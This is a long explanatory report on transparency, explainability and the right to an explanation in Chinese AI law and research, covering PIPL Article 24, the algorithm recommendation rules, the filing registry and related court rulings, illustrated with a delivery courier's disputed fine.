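# Transparency and explainability requirements in Chinese AI regulation and research

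## What transparency and explainability mean, and who writes China's AI rules

In December 2021, Chinese regulators signed rules that require companies to disclose and explain how their algorithms recommend content or dispatch workers. The rules took effect in March 2022, and later rules cover generative AI. Companies give some of this information to users and more to government agencies, which publish part of what they receive. Over roughly the same period, Chinese laboratories have begun studying what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. Lawyers and researchers use the same Chinese words for both efforts, though the work is quite different. Neither was designed to let one country check another's AI models, but both are relevant to whether that could be done.

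### One fine and four audiences

In 2026 a courier in a city in Henan province accepted an order, rode to the shop and found it open to walk-in customers but not taking delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform ruled this a violation and fined him 50 yuan (about seven US dollars). It rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the merchant's information. The business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) reported the case in *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026), using the pseudonym Li Ming for the courier.

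*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that by 2020 the two dominant delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, were using machine learning to assign deliveries to couriers, set expected delivery times, choose routes and set the pay for each trip. It is therefore reasonable to ask the platforms to explain these decisions, though what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking.

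Li Ming needs to know why he received this particular fine and what evidence would reverse it. A general description of the penalty system would help him little, but that is mainly what the draft labour rules published by the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security on 8 October 2026 provide for. The journalist 刘 (2026) reported in *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？* that companies would have to explain the basic principles, influencing factors, purpose and main mechanisms of algorithms that affect workers' interests. Answers about individual decisions would come through a separate duty, described by the Xinhua reporter 张 (2026) in *新就业形态劳动者权益保障新规回应哪些关切*, to have a person reply within 48 hours when a worker disputes pay or an appraisal.

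A regulator would learn little from one fine. It would want to know how the rule affects all couriers, including how often the platform fines them for a shop's mistake and how many appeals succeed. It can also demand data that the company would never show a courier. The October draft has companies explain their algorithms to government departments as well as to workers, and it puts the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online services and AI, in charge of overseeing them.

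The public (customers, journalists, people considering the job) needs enough information to judge and compare platforms, but not anyone's personal records. Some of this information is already available. Sheehan found Meituan's statement, in the public part of a government registry, that its algorithm generates four estimates of delivery time and uses the longest. A company researcher quoted in Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) says Meituan has also held 11 rounds of algorithm disclosure for its riders, covering how it assigns orders and sets prices and penalties. Outsiders can read and debate such statements but cannot easily check them.

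Suppose the same company also trains a large language model, and a foreign inspector, acting for another government or an international body, wants to know whether the model can break into computer networks. The inspector cannot compel answers and may trust neither the company nor its home government. So beyond a clear description, the inspector needs evidence that would have been different if the company's claim were false.

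The idea that explanations depend on their audience also appears outside China. A technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) ties methods of explanation to the objectives of different stakeholders, including academia, industry, policy makers and end users. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention foreign inspectors.

### The words and their translations

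Transparency (透明度) means disclosing facts about a system, such as its purpose, data, mechanism and limits, to a specified audience. Explainability means being able to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output. Interpretability means understanding what a model computes internally, whether or not anyone tells the person affected. Li Ming's platform would be transparent if it published its whole penalty rule, and it would be explaining its decision if it told him which document was missing and why that mattered. Neither would require interpretability if a person wrote the penalty rule.

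English-speaking researchers have not agreed on how explainability differs from interpretability, and Chinese has one word, 可解释性, for both. Its root, 解释, means both to explain something to someone and to interpret it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued with its own English text, shows how broad the word is. Under the heading of explainability, the committee asks for clear explanation of a system's "internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces, and output results". Interpretability research deals with the internal structure, while a user would ask about the output results. A summary of the same document by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, also titled *AI Safety Governance Framework*, lists the problem as "poor interpretability", which is also an acceptable translation.

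A reader who sees "interpretability" in a translated Chinese policy may conclude that regulators expect developers to trace the computation inside their models, when a plain description of the system's inputs and outputs might satisfy the clause. Conversely, a reader may expect a Chinese laboratory's paper on 可解释性 to help users understand a system, when it may deal entirely with the model's internals and offer users nothing. It helps to check in each text what is to be explained, and to whom.

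TC260 wants explainability for a reason closer to a regulator's than to a courier's. It objects that nobody can predict or trace the outputs of opaque models, which makes faults slow to correct and responsibility hard to assign. In a separate part of the framework, the committee asks developers to disclose their products' principles, capabilities, uses and risks. It therefore distinguishes transparency from explanation, though it treats explanation and interpretation as one idea.

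The word 安全 (ānquán) causes more confusion because it means both safety and security. In English, AI safety usually concerns harm from a system's own behaviour or from misuse, while security suggests protection against attackers or protection of the state. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from a research institute under the industry ministry, uses 安全 for what a translator would call AI safety, network security and data security. Official English usage is also inconsistent. The China Daily page that carries Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, has "AI Safety Governance Framework" in the article and "security governance framework" in a linked headline.

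A Chinese "safety" result can mean something different from a British or American one. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes, describes FlagEval, a test platform from the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. FlagEval's "safety and values" category covers whether a model helps with cyberattacks, reveals private information or produces content "harmful to the national image". A good score therefore combines protection against cyberattacks and privacy leaks with protection of the national image, which a foreign reader would want to see separately. The survey also cites Sheehan's view that the Communist Party's phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" has historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology.

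安全 also covers more than censorship and state security. The risks listed in TC260's 2024 framework include AI helping with biological and chemical weapons and AI escaping human control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in the roadmap that followed a growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models.

### Why a neural network is hard to explain

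In Li Ming's case, the only obstacle may have been the company's silence. If an engineer had written the penalty rule by hand ("if a courier cancels after accepting, deduct 50 yuan"), someone could find that line of code, read it out and change it, so disclosure would solve most of the problem.

A neural network has no such line. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f, so that its output is

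f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

That output feeds into units in the next layer. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights, compares the network's output with the desired one over a very large number of examples, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers write the procedure that sets the weights, rather than the weights themselves, and a large language model has billions of them. A single weight usually means nothing by itself and contributes to many unrelated answers.

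Even a completely open model still needs explaining. Some developers release open weights, meaning that they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and examine the model. Outsiders then have white-box access, which lets them see the weights and the internal activity, while ordinary users have black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. But the weights are billions of numbers, which do not by themselves explain why the model gave a particular answer.

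Much research on explanation analyzes a model's output after it has been produced. Suppose a network sets the fee for a trip at 6 yuan. An analyst can lengthen the distance, take away the rain or move the order to noon, and record how the fee changes each time. If only distance makes much difference, "it was a short trip" is a fair explanation, and a courier can use it. But it describes only the pattern around one output. Two networks that compute the fee differently could yield the same explanation, yet set different fees for an input the analyst never tried. The reasons a language model writes for its own answers need the same caution, because they are also output and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

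Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for specific parts inside a model that produce a behaviour, then change those parts and see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. They intervene because a pattern of internal activity can accompany a behaviour without causing it. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to name. None of this would help Li Ming much. It could matter more to a foreign inspector, because a company can pick the most flattering explanation of an output, and a claim about internals that holds up under intervention is harder to distort. But the inspector would need white-box access to test the claim, which is a lot to ask of a foreign company.

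### Who writes the rules

China has no single AI law and no dedicated AI regulator. Several agencies share the work of regulating AI. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

The CAC is the closest thing China has to an AI regulator. It led the drafting of most AI-specific rules, runs the filing and assessment procedures and carries out enforcement campaigns. It is also the country's main online censorship office, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* names it as the body most likely to block a model on safety grounds. It has few technical staff for this much work. According to Sheehan, it may consult more than a hundred outside experts on one regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of the text. It then circulates the draft among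 its own bureaus and other ministries, opens it to public comment and sends it to the ministries again. Academics and companies therefore have several chances to influence what a duty to explain will mean.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and takes part in work on standards and ethics. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and innovation policy. Other ministries co-sign rules that affect their fields or write their own, as the labour ministry did with its October draft.

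TC260 writes most of China's AI safety standards. It is formally a committee of the national standards body, but it works under the CAC's guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* treats the committee's framework as a channel for the CAC's influence. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank inside the industry ministry. It makes no binding rules, but it has considerable influence over companies because it has run third-party AI evaluations since 2018 and manages an industry alliance.

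The texts these bodies produce differ in force:

| Instrument | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Departmental rule (部门规章), often titled "measures" or "provisions" | The CAC or a ministry, alone or jointly | Binding, but below a law |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Standardization Administration of China | Binding in its specified area |
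| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China | Voluntary, though regulators use it as a benchmark |
| Framework, technical document or guiding opinion | TC260 or government departments | Not binding as law |

Higher-ranking texts carry more force but are not necessarily more detailed. The law professor Ban Xiaohui told 刘 that the labour draft, as a departmental rule, would carry more force than the guiding opinions and guidelines it builds on. The Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI in 2025, but Legal 500 notes that the article sets no detailed compliance duties. Sheehan similarly notes that the first algorithm rules left the contents of a filing vague. Detailed requirements tend to appear in lower-ranking texts whose legal weight is uncertain. For example, 贾 points out in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that TC260's 2024 requirements for generative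 AI have no compulsory force, and that their effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use them.

Companies deal with these texts mostly through a few procedures. In a filing (备案), a company submits prescribed information about an algorithm or model to the CAC, which issues a number and publishes part of the record. A security assessment (安全评估) is a required review of a service's risks by the provider or the authorities, before or during the service's operation. "Security" is the usual translation, but the 2024 requirements cover training text and model behaviour as well as protective measures.

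Evaluation means giving a model tasks or questions and scoring what it does. Verification requires stronger evidence, which lets one party confirm another's claim about a model without trusting that party. Meituan's statement about its four time estimates, for example, is part of a filing. A tester who placed a thousand orders and compared the promised times would be evaluating the system. To verify the statement, someone who trusts neither Meituan nor the tester would also need proof that the program tested was the one dispatching couriers that day.

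## From ethical principles to a legal right to an explanation, 2017–2021

Explainability entered Chinese AI policy as a research problem in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set national goals up to 2030. According to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group that translates Chinese technology policy, the State Council called for basic research into machine learning with "high interpretative and strong generalization capabilities". In the plan's provisions on supervision, it listed interpretability with complexity, risk and uncertainty as things to consider when evaluating AI products. It also called for an "open and transparent AI supervision system", which would make the supervision transparent but not necessarily the AI. The plan mostly assigned work to ministries, companies and research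 bodies, and gave people turned down by an algorithm no means of obtaining an explanation.

In June 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published eight governance principles. Under the fifth, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), AI systems should "continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" and gradually become auditable and traceable. The Chinese original, by the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), uses 可解释性 for "explainability" and places it under a heading that means "safe and controllable". So the committee treated explainability as a means of keeping control of a system. Other principles address the people affected. The fourth protects their right to know and to choose in matters of privacy, and the sixth calls for notice of possible risks. Words like "continuously" and "gradually" also leave no point at which a developer has clearly failed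 to comply. The entry in the AGORA policy database, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), calls the principles "aspirational", which seems fair.

The same committee's ethical norms of 25 September 2021 are longer and a little more practical. Under Article 12, as translated in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), developers should improve transparency, interpretability and "understandability", and work towards AI that is verifiable and predictable. Under Article 16, suppliers should tell users clearly that a product uses AI, state its functions and limits, and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode, but the article does not call for explanations of the AI's decisions. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes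 that the norms specify no means of enforcement and no punishment.

None of the three documents was enforceable, but they influenced later law. The Cyberspace Administration of China's March 2022 commentary, *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, cites the 2019 principles as an example of the ethics behind Article 4 of the new recommendation algorithm rules. Article 4 mentions openness and transparency, but not explainability.

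### The first binding duties

Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, is an early binding rule on personalised algorithms. It requires a business that tailors search results to a consumer's interests or habits to also offer results that are not tailored, but it does not require the business to explain how the tailoring works. Wen and Zhu, legal scholars at Wuhan University, count the law among those that lawmakers wrote or amended with 大数据杀熟 (using data to charge loyal customers more) in mind. In *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (2025), they argue that consumer law is clearly limited in what it can do against this practice, and that data protection law can stop it earlier by controlling the information it depends on.

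That law is the Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature passed on 20 August 2021 and which took effect on 1 November. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) gives an English version with the Chinese text. Article 24 has three paragraphs, which do not all apply to the same decisions.

The first paragraph covers any automated decision that uses personal information. The company must guarantee that the decision-making is transparent and the result fair, and it may not unreasonably vary prices or other terms between people. The paragraph does not specify to whom the decision-making should be transparent. The second paragraph covers marketing and information pushed to individuals, for which the company must offer an option that ignores their personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

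The right to an explanation is in the third paragraph, which applies only when an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests. That person may require the company to explain, and may refuse to let it decide solely by automated means.

Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse or assess someone's behaviour, habits, interests, or financial, health, credit or other status, and then make a decision. The program does not have to involve machine learning. The definition would still seem to fit if Li Ming's platform used a program to fine him for his cancellation under a rule that an engineer wrote by hand.

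Translations of the third paragraph of Article 24 differ. In DigiChina's, a person may "require" the company "to explain the matter". The official English text, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), gives a right to "request clarification", which sounds weaker. The Chinese, 要求……予以说明, allows either translation. The verb 说明 means to explain or clarify, and is a different word from the 解释 in 可解释性 (interpretability). Article 24 therefore requires companies to give an account of a decision, but not to use interpretable models to make it.

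Article 24 is just as brief about the right to refuse. It does not specify whether a person must make the decision again, or how much human involvement is enough for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. Having an employee approve whatever the program recommends might satisfy the wording, but would do little for the person who objected.

Other articles provide some means of enforcement. Under Article 50, companies must set up a convenient way to receive requests and must give reasons when they reject one, and anyone whose request is rejected may sue. Under Article 69, a company whose handling of personal information has harmed someone must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Regulators can order corrections and fine a company that refuses up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the limit rises to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual revenue. These penalties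 made transparency a legal duty for the first time in this sequence of texts.

Article 55 also requires a company to assess the impact on personal information protection before it uses personal information for automated decisions, and to record how it handles the information. The same duty applies to sensitive information, transfers abroad and some other activities. Under Article 56, the assessment must cover whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary; how the processing affects people's rights and what the security risks are; and whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. The company must keep the assessment report for at least three years.

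An assessment of this kind need not explain how the algorithm reaches its results. A company could describe a credit model's purpose, legal basis and safeguards without recording which factors usually lead to rejection. The affected person also has no stated right to read the report. China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) noted soon after the law took effect that the law leaves open whether companies must publish these reports, and how much of them. Regulators have much more access, because Article 63 lets them copy relevant records, carry out on-site inspections and examine equipment.

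### What Article 24 leaves open

The law does not define a major effect. A refused mortgage would presumably qualify, but a 50-yuan fine is a harder case. Niu and Chen (Chen works at a Shanghai court) propose in *自动化决策权利对抗体系的完善* (2024) that the effect must be substantive and negative, and must bear on the person's rights or duties. Li Ming's fine was negative and changed what the platform owed him, but whether it was substantive may depend on whether a judge looks at one fine or a month of them. Liu and Zhao, who work at another Shanghai court, suggest in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024) that judges should assess major effects differently at different stages. In the meantime, the company is the first to decide whether it owes an explanation.

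It is also unclear whether the company has to explain its system or the individual decision. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant could list the factors its program considers or say that two late payments in March put the applicant's score below the cut-off. In *算法解释权* (2024), Ben finds the structure of the right unclear and examines who may use it, when, and what content they may request. The timing limits the content, because before a decision the company can only describe its system.

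The rest of the law gives some support to the more demanding reading of Article 24. Article 48 already entitles people to an explanation of a company's rules for handling personal information, whether or not a decision has a major effect on them. If a general description also satisfied Article 24, that article's right to an explanation would add little. But this is an inference from the law's structure, and a company can reply that the legislature could easily have written "the individual decision" if it had meant that.

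Some explanations fall between a general description and a full reconstruction. In a discussion of European law in *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐*, 黃, a professor at National Taiwan University, distinguishes subject-centred from model-centred explanations. Subject-centred explanations tell people about others who received similar decisions. Model-centred explanations outline the training data and describe the type of model, its most important factors and how well it performs. Neither includes the weight of each factor or the source code, which 黃 considers too complicated to mean much to most people and which could reveal trade secrets.

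The Personal Information Protection Law does not mention trade secrets, so Article 24 contains no exception for them, but companies can still rely on other law. According to *The Legal Status and Regulating Pathway of Algorithms in Private Law*, an algorithm that does not qualify for a patent can be protected as a trade secret. Courts have also protected models under unfair competition law. A casebook from Beijing's municipal office for law-based governance, *科技法治典型案例集* (2026), describes a dispute over an AI filter that turned users' faces into comic characters. One company released its filter in June 2020, and a competitor released a very similar one seven weeks later. Two Beijing courts treated the model's structure and parameters as a protected competitive interest, and the competitor had to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

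To reach this result, the first court had technical experts compare the two models, including their convolutional layers and activation functions (parts of the network's internal design). A court can therefore examine a model's internals without making them public. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish parameters or send them to every rejected applicant, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a court's experts. It is weaker still as a reason not to tell an applicant plainly which facts decided their case.

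The European Union has gone further in settling these points. Its General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued over that phrase for years. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in a case about an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a contract because of insufficient credit standing. According to IDPC's *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), the court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. China's Article 24 states the right to an explanation more directly than the European regulation, but it does not specify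 what the explanation must enable the person to do, and it has no such procedure for trade secrets.

### Should individuals or regulators hold companies to account?

Chinese scholars disagree about how much an individual right can achieve. *商业算法自动化决策的私权构建与实现* (2024) argues that people affected by commercial algorithms need rights to know about the algorithm, to have it explained and to refuse its decision. It argues partly from dignity, holding that these rights protect people's independence and keep them from becoming mere objects of a technical process, and so matter even where an explanation would not change the outcome.

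Cui and Xia argue in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究* (2024) that technical and institutional obstacles make complete transparency neither realistic nor reasonable, and that the aim should be limited transparency suited to the setting. They think administrative regulation can best secure it, through filing, supervision of companies' compliance and penalties for improper disclosure. Wang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, similarly expects the CAC, with its technical and professional resources, to deter violations more efficiently than individual lawsuits. But Wang also wants stronger private enforcement and would add algorithm audits.

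An takes a middle position in *算法透明层次论* (2023). He finds Article 24 too general and thinks current rules are inconsistent about what kind of duty transparency is. He values transparency both as a tool for improving algorithms and proving things about them, and for its own sake, because it supports trust and human dignity and checks those who control algorithms. He would match these aims to what explanation techniques can do, using a mix of soft, intermediate and strict rules.

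The case for relying on regulators to detect price discrimination is strong, because an honest explanation of one price might not reveal that loyal customers pay more. But a filing system gives a courier like Li Ming nobody to ask about his fine, so filing and individual explanations work better together. The recommendation algorithm rules partly combine them, since Article 17 repeats the duty to explain major effects.

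### Explanations in court

Published rulings on users' demands for an explanation are rare, partly because Article 24 is vague. Liu and Zhao say this vagueness has left courts without consistent standards for reviewing explanations. They propose a four-part test: whether the conditions for the right are met, what the explanation contains, how detailed it must be in the setting, and what liability follows. Niu and Chen add that Article 24 lacks procedural remedies. Article 50 does allow a user to sue after a company rejects a request, but a company that replies only in generalities can claim that it did not reject the request.

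Users who do sue often have little success or choose other grounds. Wen and Zhu describe consumer victories over data-based price discrimination as extremely rare. In one case in the Beijing casebook, a user who complained of algorithmic discrimination by a ride-hailing platform sued for abuse of market dominance. For most people, the sums at stake are also too small to justify a lawsuit over an explanation.

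The clearest ruling so far came from a contract dispute. In *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the Beijing Internet Court describes a user, Tang, who posted a little over two hundred characters of advice, including that a job that pays little can still open up a new perspective and that a long holiday is a good time to learn to drive. The platform decided that the post contained unlabelled AI-generated text, hid it, and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied having used AI, appealed to the platform without success, and then sued.

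The court accepted that the platform could check posts for unlabelled AI text, because the platform's published rules formed part of the user agreement. It also said that a user should normally offer preliminary evidence of human authorship, such as a draft or source file. But people do not keep drafts of a quick online answer, so it would have been unreasonable to expect one from Tang. Because the platform controlled the detection tool and judged the result, the court expected it to prove its finding or give a reasonable explanation, but the platform did neither. A human reviewer had looked at the post, but the platform expected human writing to show very obvious human emotion, a standard the court found neither scientific nor persuasive.

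The platform lost for breach of contract. It had to restore the post and delete the record of the violation, and the judgment became final after it withdrew its appeal. It did not have to disclose anything about the detector. The duty to explain worked as a rule of evidence, under which a platform that punishes a user based on an algorithm's output and cannot account for the result may lose the case. This was probably better for Tang than a technical description. But it also means the ruling gives little guidance on what would have counted as an adequate explanation, such as whether a detection score with a known error rate would have been enough.

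The court's summary does not mention Article 24, and it is doubtful whether the article would have applied. This kind of detector assesses a text, while the statutory definition covers assessing a person's behaviour, habits or status. A one-day ban might not be a major effect either. Under contract law, Tang did not have to argue either point, and this may well be the easier route for other platform users. However, the court tied its reasoning to text written on the spot, and China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains that "typical cases" like this one guide lower courts but do not bind them as precedents.

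The platform produced one official document in its defence, the filing record for its algorithm, but the court could not establish that the record was related to the dispute.

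## The recommendation algorithm rules and the filing registry, from 2021

Platforms have filing records like that one because of the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions. Four agencies issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC coordinates enforcement, which it shares with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) provides an English translation with the Chinese text.

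The rules define "recommendation" broadly. Article 2 covers programs that generate, personalise or rank content, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions, as long as a company uses them to provide information to users online. This includes video feeds, a shop's search results and the program that sends Li Ming his orders.

### The duties, article by article

Explainability appears only in Article 12, which encourages but does not require companies to make their rules for searching, ranking, selecting, pushing and displaying content more transparent and explainable. The Chinese word is 可解释性, which DigiChina translates here as "understandability". The stated purpose is to avoid harming users and to reduce disputes.

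Article 16 is binding and requires a company to tell users clearly that it uses a recommendation algorithm, and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms "in a suitable manner". The company must give this information to all its users, so a single text can serve hundreds of millions of people. The article does not specify how detailed the text must be.

Article 17 requires the company to offer users either an option that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. The company must also let users choose or delete the tags it uses to target them. Where an algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests, the company must explain "according to the law" and bear responsibility. Like Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, Article 17 uses the verb 说明 for "explain" and does not define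 a major effect. Article 22 also requires the company to run a complaints channel with a clear procedure and a time limit for replies.

Regulators can get much more information under Article 28, which has the CAC and other agencies assess and inspect algorithms and requires companies to keep network logs, cooperate, and provide the technical and data support the agencies need. Article 29 requires inspectors to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, which weakens a company's case for withholding such material from them. It also means couriers and journalists will see little of what inspections find, unless the agencies choose to publish findings with the confidential details removed.

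Article 31 sets the penalties for breaking Articles 16 and 17 but does not mention Article 12. If another law already sets a penalty, regulators apply that law. Otherwise they start with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 to 14,000 US dollars). For a large platform, the suspension would matter far more than the fine. A refusal to explain an automated decision might also break the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows much higher fines. The Provisions set no fine of their own for companies that obstruct inspectors, but refer regulators to other laws.

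### From the draft to the final text

The CAC's draft of August 2021 was stricter about explanation but had lower fines. The main differences from the final text, based on DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), are these:

| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent and explainable ranking rules | Required, with a possible fine | Encouraged, with no penalty |
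| What companies publish | Operating mechanisms | Main operating mechanisms |
| Explanation of major effects | Users who believe they are affected may demand an explanation and a remedy; no fine in the rules themselves | Company must explain and bear responsibility where the effect is major; fine possible |
| User tags | Users may choose, revise or delete them; no discriminatory or biased tags | Users may choose or delete them; no explicit ban on biased tags |
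| Logs | Kept for at least six months | Kept as other law requires |
| Fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

The change to the duty to explain matters most for someone like Li Ming. Under the draft, he could have demanded an explanation if he believed the algorithm had a major effect on him. Under the final text, the effect must actually be major, and the company judges that first, as under Article 24. But the draft attached no fine to this duty, so a company could have ignored him with little consequence. The final text gives regulators more power to enforce the duty.

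Critics had already questioned whether companies could explain such systems at all. An article on the draft in The Diplomat pointed out that a recommendation algorithm weighs a very large number of signals, many of which keep changing, and continually adjusts to users' responses. A particular result is often impossible to reproduce and hard to explain afterwards for these reasons.

The objection combines two problems, the first of which is record-keeping. If a company saves the inputs and scores behind a decision, it can reconstruct the decision later, even if the system has since changed. Saving them for every video in every feed would be expensive, but saving them for each fine or account ban should not be, so the objection is weaker against explaining penalties than against explaining feeds. The second problem is that the saved inputs may not be enough to explain the decision if a neural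 network produced the score. The objection hardly affects Article 16, because a company can describe a system's purpose and main mechanism even while its outputs change by the minute.

*Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts deep learning with linear regression, which gives each input a weight that anyone can read. The commentator hoped that the rules would push companies towards algorithms that people can understand and audit, but he doubted that regulators could tell whether a company had really audited its algorithm. Unlike an illegal post, which is evident once someone finds it, the effects of a recommendation system show up only statistically, over a long period and across many users.

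Users can turn off recommendations without understanding the algorithm, which makes the off switch the most usable of these measures. The commentator found it in several major apps, but it took some effort even though he works in IT and was looking for it. He suggested that companies should have to ask for permission before personalising anything. According to The Diplomat's article, few people would probably use the switch anyway, either because they like what the algorithm selects or because they would not bother. The switch also does not help people who supply content or labour through a platform. A writer cannot use it to find out why the platform shows her posts to nobody, and a courier who could switch off dispatch would get no orders.

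### What a company files and what the public sees

Filing under Article 24 is compulsory for services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that can influence what many people think or get them to act together. The category is broad in practice, since the registry includes Meituan's algorithm for estimating delivery times. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the duty even more broadly, as covering any company in China that uses recommendation algorithms to provide online information services. However, a reviewer's comment left in the document quotes the narrower wording of Article 24.

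A company files online within ten working days after it starts the service, so filing is not a licence that it needs before launch. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents:

- a letter of commitment
- an account of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security
- a security self-assessment report
- the text that the company proposes to publish

If the materials are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must give its reasons. Once the filing is accepted, the company displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information, and reports any later changes within ten working days. If the company used false materials to obtain the filing, the authorities cancel it and, in serious cases, impose the same fines as under Article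 31.

Article 25 gives officials no power to reject a complete filing, even if the description is vague or the algorithm seems unfair. If they find a self-assessment unconvincing, they can inspect the company under Article 28.

Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used screenshots in the registry's user manual to work out part of what the CAC receives. Companies must name each dataset they used to train the model, whether open-source or their own, and give its source. They must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment as a PDF. The manual mentions sections on the algorithm's strategy and on its risks and how to prevent them, but does not show those pages. Sheehan and Du concluded that the government was not getting the code or direct access to the algorithms, contrary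 to what some observers had assumed.

The public sees much less. In August 2022 the CAC released a first batch of 30 entries, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du give the example of the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, which ranks the topics of the moment. According to the entry, the score is

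(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient.

Suppose one topic scores 60 for search and 20 each for discussion and dissemination, with a coefficient of 0.8. Its total is 100 × 0.8 = 80. A second topic scores only 30 for search and 20 for each of the others, but its coefficient is 1.2, so its total is 70 × 1.2 = 84, and it ranks higher. The formula therefore shows that a topic with fewer searches can outrank another if people interact with it more. But it does not define interaction, the period over which Weibo counts, or the possible values of the coefficient, so nobody outside the company can calculate a real score. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

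The formula also has no term for human intervention, although Article 11 of the same rules requires platforms to set up mechanisms for it. Platforms must also promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places, including hot search lists. If a topic drops off the list, a user who has read the entry still cannot tell whether people lost interest or an editor removed it.

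Meituan's entry is better than Weibo's because it makes a claim that could be tested, that the system uses the longest of four time estimates. Couriers still can't check this themselves, because they see only the final time and can't compare it with the other three. An entry as general as Weibo's could fit many versions of an algorithm and almost any individual result, which helps explain why a court might not connect a filing record with a dispute over one user's post.

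The registry may be more useful to the CAC. Sheehan and Du argue that it gives officials a rough map of the country's influential algorithms, which helps them decide what to ask for next. It is less certain how much officials can do with the answers. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Sheehan and Du also compare the registry with model cards, the short documents in which some developers describe a model's uses and limits. Model cards often compare a model's performance across groups of people so that readers can look for bias, while the registry concentrates on security and leaves that judgement to the government.

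### The campaign of 2024 and 2025

The filing rules told regulators which algorithms existed. In late 2024 they turned to what the algorithms were doing. The four agencies issued a notice on 12 November that began a campaign lasting until 14 February 2025, as the lawyer 蔡 explains in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. It had five targets:

- feeds that show people more and more of the same thing ("information cocoons")
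- manipulated rankings
- algorithms that harm gig workers for profit
- charging loyal customers more
- a lack of services that use algorithms for users' benefit

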